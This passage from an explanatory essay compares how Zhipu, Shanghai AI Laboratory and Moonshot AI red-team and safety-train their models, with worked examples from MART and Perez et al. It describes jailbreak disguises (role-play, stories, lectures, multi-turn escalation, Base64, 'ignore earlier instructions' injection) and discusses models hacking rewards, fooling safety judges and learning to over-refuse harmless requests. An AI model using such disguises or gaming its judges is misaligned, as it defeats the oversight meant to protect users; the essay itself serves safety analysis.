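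*When Choices Become Risks* (2026) gives more reason for caution about tests like SafetyBench, which it describes as measuring safety knowledge, value judgement or apparent alignment. It cites studies in which models changed their answers when the options were reordered, and behaved differently when they had to write freely instead of choosing. Ganguli and colleagues had already found a related problem. In their earlier work, a prompt asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless had reduced toxic answers on a fixed test, but the prompt made no significant difference when crowdworkers attacked the model.

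SafetyBench and the GLM-4 report both list Jie Tang, Minlie Huang, Xiao Liu and Lindong Wu as authors. Zhipu's only published safety figures for GLM-4 therefore come from a test that its own colleagues designed. This is no sign of favouritism, since the questions are public and other companies' models do well on them.

Attack success rates for the January and May versions of GLM-4 would have been more useful, as would before-and-after figures for Yi.

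### GLM-4.5 and GLM-5

*GLM-4.5*, Zhipu and Tsinghua's summer 2025 report on a model with 355 billion parameters, no longer mentions a red team. Its only safety test is SafetyBench, on which the model scored 89.9 per cent, close to Kimi K2 at 90.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 89.7. Six of the seven models compared scored within three points of one another, so the test does little to distinguish between good models.

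The report describes all 11,435 questions but does not specify which ones Zhipu used. Nearly every category score in the comparison is a multiple of a third of a percentage point, as 300 questions per category would produce, so Zhipu probably used the filtered Chinese subset again. If so, GLM-4.5 improved on GLM-4 by 2.7 points, and more than half of that gain came from unfairness and bias. The GLM-4.5 team still names that category as the one with room for improvement. The team also interprets the illegal activities score as a sign that the model is good at preventing harmful responses on the subject, although the model only had to choose from a set of answers.

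Safety remained part of preference training. Zhipu assembled about 5,000 prompts in 139 narrow categories, and annotators compared the model's answers on criteria including instruction following, safety and factual correctness. The report does not mention attack prompts among the 5,000.

Human corrections may have played a smaller part in SFT for GLM-4.5 than for earlier models. Zeng and colleagues had found authentic human prompts and interactions vital to alignment quality and preferable to model-generated responses. For GLM-4.5, Zhipu trained separate expert models for reasoning, agentic work (using tools over many steps) and general chat, then collected millions of their outputs to train the final model. An annotator's warning about honey could still shape the chat expert, but the final model would learn it mainly from the expert's responses.

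One part of GLM-4.5's training resembles red-teaming but does not target safety. The model sometimes mixed languages, repeated itself or made formatting mistakes, often in fewer than 1 per cent of its outputs. Ordinary training prompts rarely triggered these faults, so they were seldom penalised. Zhipu therefore searched for prompts that were very likely to trigger them and trained the model on those. If a fault appears in 1 per cent of outputs, 10,000 ordinary prompts would expose it about 100 times, while 10,000 prompts that trigger it half the time would expose it about 5,000 times. The same reasoning would apply to rare unsafe answers, but Zhipu reports using it only for faults of language and format.

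The GLM-4.5 report discloses less about red-teaming than the GLM-4 report did, even though Zhipu signed the same industry commitments as 01.AI between the two, about seven months before GLM-4.5 came out. This doesn't prove that Zhipu had disbanded its red team, since the experts promised in those commitments may have done their work without anyone writing it up.

*GLM-5*, from February 2026, mainly compares models on agentic, reasoning and coding tasks. Zhipu also built a new internal test suite, CC-Bench-V2, for web interfaces, server-side code and long programming jobs. High scores on these tests don't indicate how the model responds to an attack. Outside testers have since examined that question with GLM-5.1.

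## Repeated rounds of finding and fixing in InternLM2

Shanghai AI Laboratory repeatedly found and fixed faults in InternLM2, whereas it is unclear whether Zhipu's red team retested GLM-4 after each retraining. Over three rounds, the laboratory's staff looked for cases of reward hacking that had appeared during reinforcement learning, built training examples against them and trained again. Cai and colleagues do not say that any of these cases involved a harmful request.

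### Turns, rewrites and rounds

Writers on red-teaming use "iteration" and "round" for three different things, and only one of them involves changing the model.

A tester who wants the fraudulent bank email may work up to it over several turns of one conversation, each turn being a question and its answer. She asks how banks word their security notices, then asks for a sample, then asks for a version that sends the customer to a new login page. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) automated such conversations at Amazon in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*. They found up to 195 per cent more safety failures in languages other than English than the usual single English prompts did, or nearly three times as many. The comparison changes both the language and the number of turns, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

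A tester can also keep rewriting a single prompt. If the model refuses to write a short story about a fraudster, she can ask for a stage play, then a training exercise for bank staff, and so on until the model complies. An attack model can automate this, as Moonshot AI's does for Kimi K2. The number of rewrites needed gives some idea of how well the model resists such attacks.

In both cases the model stays the same, so there is no fix to test, as there would be after retraining. Readers can rarely tell from the words alone which kind of repetition a writer means. In *MTSA* (2025), a paper on safety in long conversations, "multi-round" describes an earlier method that retrains the model between attacks, and "multiple rounds" describes another that apparently just keeps questioning it. Cai and colleagues mostly use "round" for the whole cycle and "iteration" for a step of reinforcement learning,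 of which InternLM2 had about 400.

### One reward model for conflicting preferences

The three rounds were meant to repair InternLM2's reward model. Meta's Llama 2 had separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness because the two can conflict. Cai and colleagues objected that extra models make training slower and more expensive, so they trained a single "conditional reward model" and gave it different system prompts, which are instructions placed ahead of a conversation. During reinforcement learning, they put a system prompt suited to the subject in front of each query and answer before the reward model scored them, but they did not show this prompt to the chat model.

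The reward model was trained on up to 2.4 million preference pairs, covering dialogue, article writing, poetry, summaries, coding, mathematics and formatted output. It is meant to reconcile harmlessness with other preferences, but Cai and colleagues do not say how many pairs concerned harmlessness.

The design works only if each query gets the right system prompt. The blunt request for a bank email would presumably get one about harmlessness. The short-story version might be classed as creative writing, and a reward model prompted to reward good prose could then score a convincing fraudulent email highly. Cai and colleagues do not explain how they matched system prompts to queries, so it is hard to know how likely such a mistake was.

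The InternLM2 team tested the system prompts by training a 7-billion-parameter reward model with and without them and measuring how often each version ranked pairs of answers correctly on six public datasets. With the prompts, accuracy rose from 68.3 to 75.4 per cent on summaries and from 72.1 to 77.2 per cent on mathematics. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, which matters most here, it rose only from 72.5 to 73.2 per cent, the smallest gain of the six. Even without the prompts, the model was far more accurate on this data than UltraRM, another team's reward model. UltraRM ranked only 37 per cent of the harmlessness pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. It evidently ranked the harmful answer higher most of the time, perhaps because that answer was more helpful.

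The main part of the reward model's loss, which counts difficult pairs more heavily than easy ones, has an adjustable exponent, γ:

−(1 − 2 × max(0, *P* − ½))^γ × log *P*

The exponent γ controls how quickly a pair's weight falls as the model becomes more confident. With γ = 0, every pair would have full weight and the formula would reduce to the ordinary loss. Cai and colleagues set γ to 2, so a pair with *P* = 0.9 has a weight of (1 − 2(0.9 − ½))² = 0.2² = 0.04.

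| Confidence in the correct ranking (*P*) | Weight | Ordinary loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.105 | 0.0042 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.511 | 0.327 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.204 | 1.204 |

The wrongly ranked pair in the last row counts about 11 times as much as the easy pair in the first row under the ordinary loss, and nearly 290 times as much under the weighted loss.

This may help to explain how so few new examples could correct a model trained on millions. Suppose the reward model ranks all 2.4 million old pairs correctly with *P* = 0.9, and staff add 100 new pairs that it ranks wrongly with *P* = 0.3. The new pairs would make up about 0.05 per cent of the ordinary loss but 1.2 per cent of the weighted loss. A share of the loss is only a rough guide to influence on training, and the calculation assumes that staff trained the model on the old and new pairs together.

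### Fast and slow repairs

Reinforcement learning tends to expose the reward model's errors, because the chat model learns to produce responses that score highly, including those the reward model overrates. Cai and colleagues trained on about 200,000 queries and used two methods to correct the errors they found. They call the combination online RLHF because the reward model is updated as new feedback arrives.

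The InternLM2 Technical Report gives no example of reward hacking, so this one is invented. Suppose the reward model has learned to rate responses with warnings as more harmless. Late in a round, the chat model responds to the request for a bank email with two sentences condemning fraud, then writes the email. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from earlier in the round refuses the request.

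The first method, the fast path, deals with patterns like this. After each round, staff look for signs of hacking and build preference pairs from the answers of early and late checkpoints. Here they would mark the early refusal as better than the late answer. According to Cai and colleagues, 20 to 100 such pairs are enough to largely stop the reward model from rewarding a given pattern. They publish no measurements, but the claim is plausible for a fault that is easy to recognise. A patch that small could also be very narrow, so the chat model might learn to put the condemnation of fraud after the email instead of before it, and staff would have to catch the new version in the next round.

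The slow path improves the reward model more generally. Professional annotators compare answers from the SFT model and from early and late stages of reinforcement learning, and the reward model is trained on their choices. This is meant to make it reliable on the high-scoring answers that the newest models write, where its mistakes do the most damage. Annotation takes time, so each round used only the human judgements available when it started. Judgements on first-round answers might not have reached the reward model until the third round, and any on third-round answers came too late to be used for InternLM2.

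Across the three rounds, the team collected "thousands" of patches and other new preference pairs. If 2,000 of these were patches, they would have covered 20 to 100 hacking patterns. Cai and colleagues do not give the actual number of patterns or identify any of them.

The InternLM2 Technical Report gives no results for individual rounds and compares the chat models only before and after all of RLHF. The 20-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 8.0 to 21.8 per cent on AlpacaEval and from 15.2 to 31.4 per cent on CompassArena, a set of Chinese questions. The model became worse at following precise instructions, such as a word limit or a ban on capital letters, and its accuracy on the IFEval test fell from 48.7 to 42.2 per cent. None of these tests measures harmlessness, and the figures don't show whether the third round added anything to the second.

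To build a classifier of code quality, the InternLM2 team's annotators reviewed its labels, refined their guidelines and retrained it, three times in all. Each time, an automatic test confirmed that the classifier still labelled the earlier samples correctly. A red team needs the same kind of test to know that old fixes have survived new training, but the InternLM2 Technical Report does not describe one for online RLHF.

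Shanghai AI Laboratory released each InternLM2 chat model in two versions, one from before RLHF and one from after. Anyone can attack both with the same prompts and compare the attack success rates, which is more than the Yi or GLM-4 reports offer. Measuring what each round contributed would require the models from between the rounds.

### Whether online RLHF counts as red-teaming

Online RLHF has many of the parts of a red-teaming programme. Staff find a failure in the current model, build examples that correct it, retrain the model and look again. The search for failures is adversarial because training pushes the chat model towards the reward model's weak points, much as an attack model probes its target. Some of the failures may well have been unsafe. If a model earns a high reward by putting a warning before a fraudulent email, it is both hacking its reward and helping a criminal, and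 a patch would address both problems.

But the stated target is the reward model, and a chat model that is free of reward hacking can still be easy to jailbreak. During reinforcement learning, the chat model responds only to the queries it is given. Cai and colleagues call their queries "diverse" but do not mention attack prompts. If no query was a disguised request for a fraudulent email, the chat model had no occasion to write one, so staff could not have noticed that failure.

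The search is also poorly suited to red-teaming because reinforcement learning looks for the highest-scoring answer, not the worst answer an attacker could draw from the model. An unsafe answer stands out only if the reward model scores it highly. Suppose the reward model correctly gives the fraudulent email a low score, but the chat model still writes it once in 50 attempts. This isn't reward hacking, so the fast path would probably miss it, but a patient attacker could get the email by asking about 50 times.

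These objections seem decisive. Online RLHF is a way of maintaining a reward model, and it may have made InternLM2 safer, but Cai and colleagues don't describe anyone trying to make the chat model behave unsafely. They could have added attack prompts to the queries and asked staff to look for unsafe answers as well as reward hacking. This would have taken little extra work, because they already had a system for repairing the faults.

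### Attack success rates for every round

Ge, Zhou and colleagues at Meta (2023) set an attack model against a target model for four rounds and measured the attack success rate in each. Their models are long out of date, but their paper, *MART*, is still a useful example of how to report red-teaming by round.

Both models began as the same 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, which the researchers had fine-tuned on a few thousand ordinary examples. People wrote about 2,400 attack prompts to start the process. The researchers used roughly 1,700 of them to train the attack model and kept the rest for testing.

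In each round, the attack model received prompts that had worked before and wrote similar ones. The target model answered them, and two reward models scored the answers, one for safety and one for helpfulness. When an answer was unsafe, its prompt went into the attack model's training data. When an answer scored well on both safety and helpfulness, it went into the target model's training data together with its prompt. Both models then trained on their new data before the next round.

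A bare refusal was usually not good enough. In one example in the paper, the target model flatly refused to write an insulting tweet. Its answer scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, and the researchers left it out. They kept an answer about avoiding tax, which explained that this was illegal and then suggested questions to ask an accountant about legal savings.

With this method, the target model mostly learned from attacks it had already resisted. Ge and colleagues trained the attack model on the attacks that succeeded. It then wrote variants, some of which the target might resist in the next round. Good answers were scarce early on, so they also collected answers the target wrote when a safety instruction preceded the prompt. In the last round of training, they sampled several answers to each prompt to find more usable ones.

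The table gives the percentage of prompts that drew an unsafe answer, as judged by the safety reward model.

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 752 prompts from Meta's annotators | 31.4 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| 2,312 prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data | 26.7 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| New prompts from the attack model | – | 29.7 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 10.2 |

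The last row shows why a red team needs fresh attacks. Between the first and second rounds, the attack success rate fell by about a third on both fixed sets but rose slightly for new attacks, because the attack model had been learning too. Reporting only the fixed sets would have made that round look much more successful.

In the fourth round, by contrast, the success rate of new attacks halved, but failures on the fixed prompt sets barely fell, with eight fewer among Meta's 752 prompts and about nine fewer among Anthropic's 2,312. The target model may have adapted to this particular attack model while learning little about attacks in general. Ge and colleagues stopped after this round, partly because too little useful training data remained. They suggested that further progress would need other jailbreaking methods or human red-teamers.

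The safety reward model both selected the training data and graded the results, so the target model could have learned to score well without becoming safer. Ge and colleagues therefore also had people judge the answers to Meta's prompts. In their judgment, failures fell from 17.2 to 8.0 per cent, a cut of about half, compared with 85 per cent according to the reward model. The reward model also found fewer failures than people did in ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the gap after training doesn't prove reward hacking, but it is a good reason to have people check any safety figure that comes from a reward model.

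Helpfulness fell slightly. Scores on Meta's own set of ordinary questions were 3 to 4 per cent lower after the fourth round than after the first, and scores on AlpacaEval hardly changed. Retraining also changed which attacks worked best. Strings of characters computed by gradient descent were the most effective attack in the first round, but they lost their effectiveness after the target model's safety fine-tuning. Anyone who tested only the original model would have wrongly concluded that these strings were the main danger.

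Ge and colleagues left longer conversations for future work. *MTSA* later applied multi-round red-teaming to attacks spread over several turns, using MART as a baseline. Its researchers pooled 3,740 harmful prompts from five published datasets and kept 2,073 as attack targets. About two-thirds of those came from machine-written datasets, whereas people wrote all of MART's starting prompts.

### Safety data in InternLM2 and Intern-S1

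Apart from online RLHF, the safety work in the InternLM2 report consists of filtering. Cai and colleagues trained their toxicity classifier on comments from a public competition and their pornography classifier on labels from Perspective API, an automatic service for rating text. They also screened the 10 million SFT examples for helpfulness and harmlessness, but don't explain how. They mention no red team and no attack prompts in the training data, and none of their benchmarks tests safety. The only attack prompts in their evaluation are in Anthropic's harmlessness data, which they used to test the reward model, not the chat model.

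Attack prompts seem to have entered the training of Intern-S1, Shanghai AI Laboratory's scientific model. *Intern-S1* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) lists safety as one of 11 categories of text examples in the first stage of post-training. The team generated several answers to each prompt and kept the best, using criteria that included accuracy, fluency and safety. If an attack always succeeds, none of the answers will be safe, so this method could not fix the weakness, and neither could Yi-Lightning's online training.

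For reinforcement learning, the next stage, the team took many of its conversation prompts from public collections. One was HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, for which the team cites Ganguli and colleagues' paper on red-teaming. Intern-S1 may therefore have been trained on some of the prompts that crowdworkers used to attack Anthropic's models. It wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. This is closer to red-teaming than adding old attacks to an SFT dataset, because it tests the current model and corrects its mistakes. But the attacks were about three years old, and nobody adapted them to Intern-S1's weaknesses.

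The scoring had two weak points. The reward model compared each answer with a reference answer from another leading model, which the team picked at random for each prompt. If that model had complied with the attack, Intern-S1 could have earned a high score for complying too. The team built this dataset "entirely through automated means", so apparently nobody checked the references. The reward model also scored only the final answer. Intern-S1 could draft the whole bank email in its reasoning, where anyone running the open weights can read it, and then refuse in its answer without lowering its score.

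Shanghai AI Laboratory built Intern-S1 on Alibaba's Qwen3, and its experiments suggested that starting from a version already trained to follow instructions was acceptable. If Intern-S1 started from such a version, it may have inherited some of its refusals from Alibaba, though training on another 5 trillion tokens could have weakened them. None of the 17 benchmarks in *Intern-S1* would show whether it did, because they test general reasoning and science. The laboratory does not mention a red team of its own.

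The laboratory then used Intern-S1 as the starting point for a trillion-parameter successor, described in *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026). Whatever Intern-S1 learned from Anthropic's old attack prompts may have passed to the new model in the same way, though training on another 6 trillion tokens could have altered it.

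## Attacks written by models in Kimi K2's training

For Kimi K2, Moonshot AI had one language model attack another to find prompts that draw unsafe answers. *Kimi K2* describes this in only a few lines. Cai and colleagues don't claim to have made a deliberate search like this for InternLM2.

### From a seed prompt to a verdict

The search began with seed prompts that people wrote about common risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. An attack model repeatedly rewrote them to imitate more sophisticated jailbreaks, such as role-play, literary narrative and academic discourse. A target model answered the prompts, and a judge model used a task-specific rubric to mark each attack as a success or failure, based on whether it had got past the target's safety training.

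In pseudocode, the loop looks roughly like this:

```
for each seed prompt written by a person:
    prompt = seed
    repeat up to N times:
        prompt  = attack model rewrites prompt
        answer  = target model replies to prompt
        verdict = judge model applies the rubric
        save prompt, answer and verdict
        if verdict is "success": stop
```

The limit N and the last line are assumptions, since the attack model might equally continue after a success to collect more versions. Moonshot AI calls the process iterative "prompt evolution", which suggests that the attack model receives the result of each attempt before writing the next. But the company does not say so, and without that feedback the model would be producing variations with no information about which ones had worked.

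Suppose the seed is a blunt request for the fraudulent bank email. The attack model first gives the request to a character in a role-play. The target refuses, so the judge records a failure. The next version asks for a short story, and the target writes one that mentions the email without quoting it. The judge records another failure because a criminal could not use the result. The third version asks for the email as material for a lecture on fraud. The target writes it out in full, the judge records a success, and the loop moves on to the next seed.

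The judge could easily have reached the opposite verdict on the second answer. If the story had quoted the email's first two sentences, the judge would still have had to choose between success and failure, and the choice would have depended on the rubric. Moonshot AI does not publish its safety rubrics.

The Kimi K2 report also omits the names of the attack, judge and target models, the number of seeds and rewrites, and the languages used. The target was most likely a version of K2. If it was an older model, the loop found that model's weaknesses rather than K2's, and K2 was trained on the results.

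The seeds are a small share of the text, but they largely determine which subjects the attacks cover. If people wrote 500 seeds and the attack model rewrote each 20 times, the loop would produce 10,000 attacks on only 500 subjects. The attack model finds new ways to disguise requests that somebody already knew were harmful. It would be unlikely to produce the mother's question about honey, which Zhipu's red team might have found, because that question has no harmful intent to disguise.

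### The method's origin in 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) described the basic method before any of the four model families existed. One model writes test questions, a target model answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. The researchers, at DeepMind and New York University, wanted to supplement human-written tests, whose cost limited their number and variety.

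The researchers tested a chatbot based on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model that is now long out of date. They also used Gopher to write the questions, giving it the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and collecting 500,000 different continuations. The classifier labelled the replies to 3.7 per cent of these as offensive, which gave the researchers 18,444 failures without anyone writing the attacks by hand.

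They then used the failures to produce harder questions. One method put failed cases into the prompt as examples, and another fine-tuned the attack model on them. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the attack model when the chatbot replied offensively, worked best. Its most aggressive form drew an offensive reply more than 40 per cent of the time.

Unlike Perez and colleagues, Moonshot AI starts its loop from human seeds, which gives it more control over the subjects and makes it easier to cover a list of known risks. Perez and colleagues' attack model could find problems nobody had listed, including innocent questions that drew offensive replies. They also compared its questions with those people had been paid to write for an earlier adversarial dataset. About 36 per cent of the human questions were offensive, compared with 2.3 per cent of the model's first 500,000 and at most 19 per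 cent of those produced with reinforcement learning. The researchers concluded that people and models tend to find different failures. Moonshot AI used both, but people chose the subjects and the model chose how to disguise the attacks, so the search may have missed failures that either would have found alone.

### Whether the verdict serves as a reward

Moonshot AI does not explain how it uses the judge's verdict in K2's training. The passage on safety appears under the heading "Verifiable Rewards Gym", alongside tasks in mathematics, coding, instruction following and faithfulness to sources. In these tasks, an automatic check of K2's answer produces a reward for reinforcement learning. This suggests that K2 earned a reward when an attack failed and none when it succeeded.

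Moonshot AI seems more likely to have used the success or failure label as a reward than to choose data for SFT, because it describes SFT in a different part of the report. But it says that the judge for faithfulness "serves as a reward model", while it ends the safety passage with the label and doesn't explain how the label was used. Engineers could have used it only to select successful attacks, then added safe answers and put the pairs into SFT. They could have produced those answers the same way as others in K2's SFT data, for which Kimi k1.5 and other in-house models wrote candidates and models or people filtered them.

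"Verifiable" is a loose term for this kind of reward. A program can run code against tests, but the judgment of a fraudulent email is another model's opinion. Under the same heading, Moonshot AI also used a judge model for instructions that a program could not check.

Even if the verdict was used as a reward, the attack model may have written all its prompts before reinforcement learning began. K2 would then have written new answers to a fixed list of attacks, much as Intern-S1 may have done with Anthropic's. Alternatively, the attack model could have kept attacking the newest version of K2, as in the rounds of Meta's MART experiment. Only the second design would have exposed weaknesses that appeared during reinforcement learning.

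### Four answers and the training objective

K2's reinforcement learning builds on a method that Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, published in January 2025 for its predecessor. For each prompt *x*, the previous version of the model writes *K* answers, *y*₁ to *y*ₖ, and training changes the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = E[ (1/K) × Σᵢ ( r(x, yᵢ) − r̄(x) − τ × log( π_θ(yᵢ | x) / π_old(yᵢ | x) ) )² ]

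Here r(x, yᵢ) is the reward for an answer and r̄(x) is the average reward of the *K* answers. The two π terms are the probabilities that the new and old versions of the model give to that answer, and E averages over all prompts. The constant τ controls how far the new version may move from the old one.

Suppose K2 writes four answers to the lecture version of the bank email request. Two only refuse, one refuses but explains how to recognise such emails, and one is the fraudulent email. If an answer gets a reward of 1 when the attack fails and 0 when it succeeds, the average reward is 0.75. Each safe answer scores 0.25 above the average, and the fraudulent email scores 0.75 below it.

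At the start, the old and new versions of the model are identical, so the logarithm is zero and the loss for this prompt is (3 × 0.25² + 0.75²) / 4 = 0.1875. Training reduces the loss by making the three safe answers more likely and the email less likely. The initial push against the email is three times as strong as the push towards any one of the safe answers. The τ term limits the change, because once the log ratio for a safe answer reaches 0.25/τ, making that answer still more likely would increase the loss.

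As in Yi-Lightning's online training, K2 would have learned nothing about safety from the prompt if all four answers had received the same verdict. If an attack works once in a hundred attempts, a set of four answers will include both safe and unsafe ones only about 4 per cent of the time. Moonshot AI used the SFT model's success rate to select moderately difficult questions for mathematics and similar problems, but it mentions no such selection for attack prompts.

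Du and colleagues derived the formula from a simpler goal. They wanted the highest average reward, minus τ times a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities had moved. The ideal solution multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(r/τ), then divides by a constant *Z* so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives an equation that holds for every answer:

r − τ log Z − τ log(π_ideal / π_old) = 0

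The training objective squares the left-hand side, with the model's current probabilities in place of the ideal ones. *Z* is hard to calculate exactly because it covers every possible answer. The k1.5 team replaced τ log *Z* with the average reward of the sampled answers and found that this worked well. The two values are close when τ is large.

The table applies the ideal solution to the four answers, assuming that the old model gives an unsafe answer exactly a quarter of the time. Moonshot AI does not publish the value of τ it used for K2, so these values are only illustrative.

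| τ | Average reward | τ log *Z* | Unsafe answers after the ideal update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 16.8% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 10.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 4.3% |

A single prompt could therefore have a modest or a drastic effect, depending on τ, whose value outsiders do not know. A smaller τ removes unsafe answers faster, but it also makes the model respond more strongly to the judge's mistakes.

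Du and colleagues describe no safety training for Kimi k1.5, and they mention neither attack prompts nor a reward for safe answers. Moonshot AI may have done safety work on k1.5 without reporting it, but it first described an attack loop in its account of K2. The k1.5 team did guard against a different kind of failure. It removed training problems if a model could easily guess the answer without working it out, since these would have rewarded lucky guesses as much as sound reasoning.

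### Attacks that converge on one style

Rewarding an attack model for success encourages it to repeat whatever works. In the most aggressive version of Perez and colleagues' reinforcement learning, 78 per cent of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often led to an offensive reply. The attack model's high success rate therefore gave little information about the chatbot's other weaknesses.

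The researchers could reduce this tendency by penalising the attack model more heavily for drifting from its starting point. With a stronger penalty, its questions were about as difficult and varied as those from the paid human adversaries, but they succeeded less often than those from the most aggressive version.

K2's human-written seeds should keep the subjects varied, since an attack model that starts from a prompt about violence cannot easily turn it into one about fraud. The seeds do much less to vary the disguises. If disguising the bank email request as a lecture works, the attack model may well use lectures for violence and discrimination too. K2 would then learn to resist attacks disguised as lectures but remain vulnerable to those disguised as stage plays. Something similar may have happened in the last round of the MART experiment.

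Moonshot AI gives role-play, literature and academic discourse as examples, which suggests that it wanted attacks in several styles. It does not report how many attacks used each style or how similar the attacks were. It also does not say whether it trained the attack model or only gave it instructions. A model that only follows instructions gets no reward for its attacks, so they would probably be less alike than those in the 2022 experiment, although it may still repeat some phrases.

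Rewriting can also remove an attack's harmful intent. When Moonshot AI tested the finished K2 with a separate tool, it found that some prompts might lose their intended meaning after several transformations. If the same thing happened in training, a request for a fraudulent email could have become a harmless request for a story about a bank clerk. K2 would answer it, and a judge that recognized the story as harmless would record a failed attack, wasting only the prompt. But a judge that relied on the original seed might record a success, and K2 would lose a reward even though its story was harmless.

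### Judges that make mistakes

Perez and colleagues warned that classifiers of harmful text are often inaccurate or biased. People can catch a classifier's false alarms by checking the answers it flags, but they won't see the failures it misses. If its verdict is used as a reward, as it may have been for K2, the model may learn from it without anyone checking it first.

The four answers to the lecture prompt show what each kind of mistake would do. The table gives each answer's reward minus the average, so a positive number makes the answer more likely and a negative number less likely.

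| Answer | Correct verdicts | Judge misses the email | Judge wrongly flags the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bare refusal | +0.25 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Second bare refusal | +0.25 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Explanation of how to recognise fraud | +0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Fraudulent email | −0.75 | 0 | −0.5 |

If the email is missed, the model learns nothing from the four answers because they all seem equally good. A false alarm is worse in one respect, because it discourages the most useful answer as strongly as the criminal one.

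False alarms also make up a larger share of the judge's flags as the target model improves. Suppose K2 gives 10,000 answers to attack prompts and 100 of them are unsafe. If the judge flags all 100 but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the safe answers, 198 of the 298 penalties, or about two-thirds, would be mistaken.

Moonshot AI has measured this sort of error before, in mathematics. Du and colleagues compared two reward models that checked answers to mathematics problems. The simpler one was right 84.4 per cent of the time, while one that reasoned step by step before answering was right 98.5 per cent of the time. A comparable accuracy figure is missing for K2's safety judge. Judging safety is probably harder, because the mathematics judge had a reference answer to compare with and reasonable people disagree about what counts as harmful.

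A target under training may also learn to fool its judge, perhaps by putting a refusal before the email, much like the warning in the InternLM2 example. Moonshot AI added a "hack-check layer" to detect a similar trick in instruction following, where a model falsely claims to have met a requirement. The same kind of check could catch false refusals, but the company describes it only for instruction following.

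K2 itself was the second judge in its training. For tasks with no clear right answer, it compared its own answers in pairs and ranked them using a set of rubrics. Moonshot AI includes safety among the aims of this "self-critique" reward, but none of the general rubrics it publishes concerns harm. They cover clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone, and they forbid opening compliments and remarks about how good the answer is. The company's data team also wrote rubrics for particular tasks, but these are unpublished.

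Moonshot AI acknowledged in 2025 that this reward may favour answers that sound confident, even where caution would be more appropriate, because its rules penalise disclaimers and hedging. If K2 answered the question about honey, a cheerful recommendation of half a teaspoon might rank above a hesitant answer that referred the mother to a doctor. A confident warning would avoid the problem, but K2 could give one only if it had learned that honey was dangerous.

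During reinforcement learning, the company kept updating K2's judgement using results from tasks with verifiable rewards. If those results included the safety verdicts, K2 could have become better at judging its own answers by learning from a good safety judge, but it could also have picked up a bad judge's errors.

### Learning to refuse too much

The inferred safety reward does not favor a helpful safe answer over a bare refusal, since both earn 1. The MART researchers addressed this by keeping only answers that scored well for both safety and helpfulness. Moonshot AI's rubrics may have included a similar requirement, but a label that records only whether the attack succeeded can reflect little about helpfulness.

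Even a small bias in the judge could then make K2 habitually give bare refusals. To take invented numbers, suppose the judge accepts every bare refusal but mistakes one explanation in 20 for a successful attack. The average reward is then 1 for refusals and 0.95 for explanations. With τ = 0.1, one ideal update would raise the odds of a refusal over an explanation by a factor of e^(0.05/0.1), or about 1.65. If K2 started with equal numbers of each, ten such updates would make bare refusals 99 per cent of the total. Real updates would be less complete, but the bias would keep increasing the share of bare refusals until something else counteracted it.

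Several parts of K2's training could have kept it from refusing too often. Moonshot AI trained K2 on many kinds of tasks together, and most of them reward useful answers. The self-critique rubrics include whether an answer fully addresses what the user wants. The company also mixed hand-picked, high-quality examples into reinforcement learning so that K2 would not forget them, as Zhipu did with human-annotated examples for ChatGLM. If these included helpful answers to delicate questions, they would have directly countered excessive refusal, but Moonshot AI does not list the examples.

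Like Yi's AlpacaEval score, K2's results on ordinary requests suggest that the model did not often refuse them. On 17 July 2025, K2 ranked first among open-source models and fifth overall on Chatbot Arena, based on more than 3,000 user votes. On Moonshot AI's own Chinese test, built from real user queries, K2's answers beat those of OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o in 65.4 per cent of comparisons and lost in 17 per cent.

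Excessive refusal, however, mostly affects harmless requests that look dangerous, and these may be rare in both tests. A novelist may ask for a scene in which a detective uncovers a fraud, and a lecturer may ask for a list of the warning signs in a fake bank email. These requests use the same literary and academic settings that K2's attack model used as disguises, so the training is most likely to have harmed users like these. *Kimi K2*, even in its February 2026 revision, does not report how often the model refuses such requests. Moonshot AI could have measured this by sending K2 a few hundred of them before and after the safety training and counting the refusals.

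## Automated testing of the finished Kimi models

Moonshot AI red-teamed Kimi K2 after training it. *Kimi K2* reports how often the model resisted attack (its passing rate) for five groups of harm and five ways of delivering an attack, alongside the rates of three rival models. The Yi, InternLM2 and GLM-4 reports contain no comparable figures.

Moonshot AI used Promptfoo, an open-source tool that writes attack prompts and analyses the answers. In Promptfoo, each plugin covers one kind of harm, and each strategy is a way of delivering the attack. The company enabled 47 plugins and paired each one with every strategy.

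| Group | Plugins | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | Hate speech, self-harm, graphic content |
| Criminal | 11 | Illegal drugs, cybercrime, copyright violations |
| Misinformation | 11 | Hallucination, political opinions, competitor endorsement |
| Privacy | 5 | Direct exposure of personal data, social engineering |
| Security | 11 | Malicious code, prompt extraction, HarmBench |

Some of the tests don't closely match the name of their group. The Misinformation group includes "Competitor endorsement", which checks whether a company's chatbot recommends a rival's product. Such a recommendation is embarrassing for the company but not usually misinformation. The Security group includes HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests on many subjects.

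Moonshot AI names the strategies without defining them. In their usual meanings, applied to the fraudulent bank email, they work like this:

- Basic sends the blunt request as it stands.
- Base64 encodes the request as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, which the model has to decode.
- Prompt injection adds text telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions.
- Iterative jailbreak has an attack model rewrite the request after each refusal.
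- Crescendo starts with an innocent question about bank notices and works up to the email over several turns.
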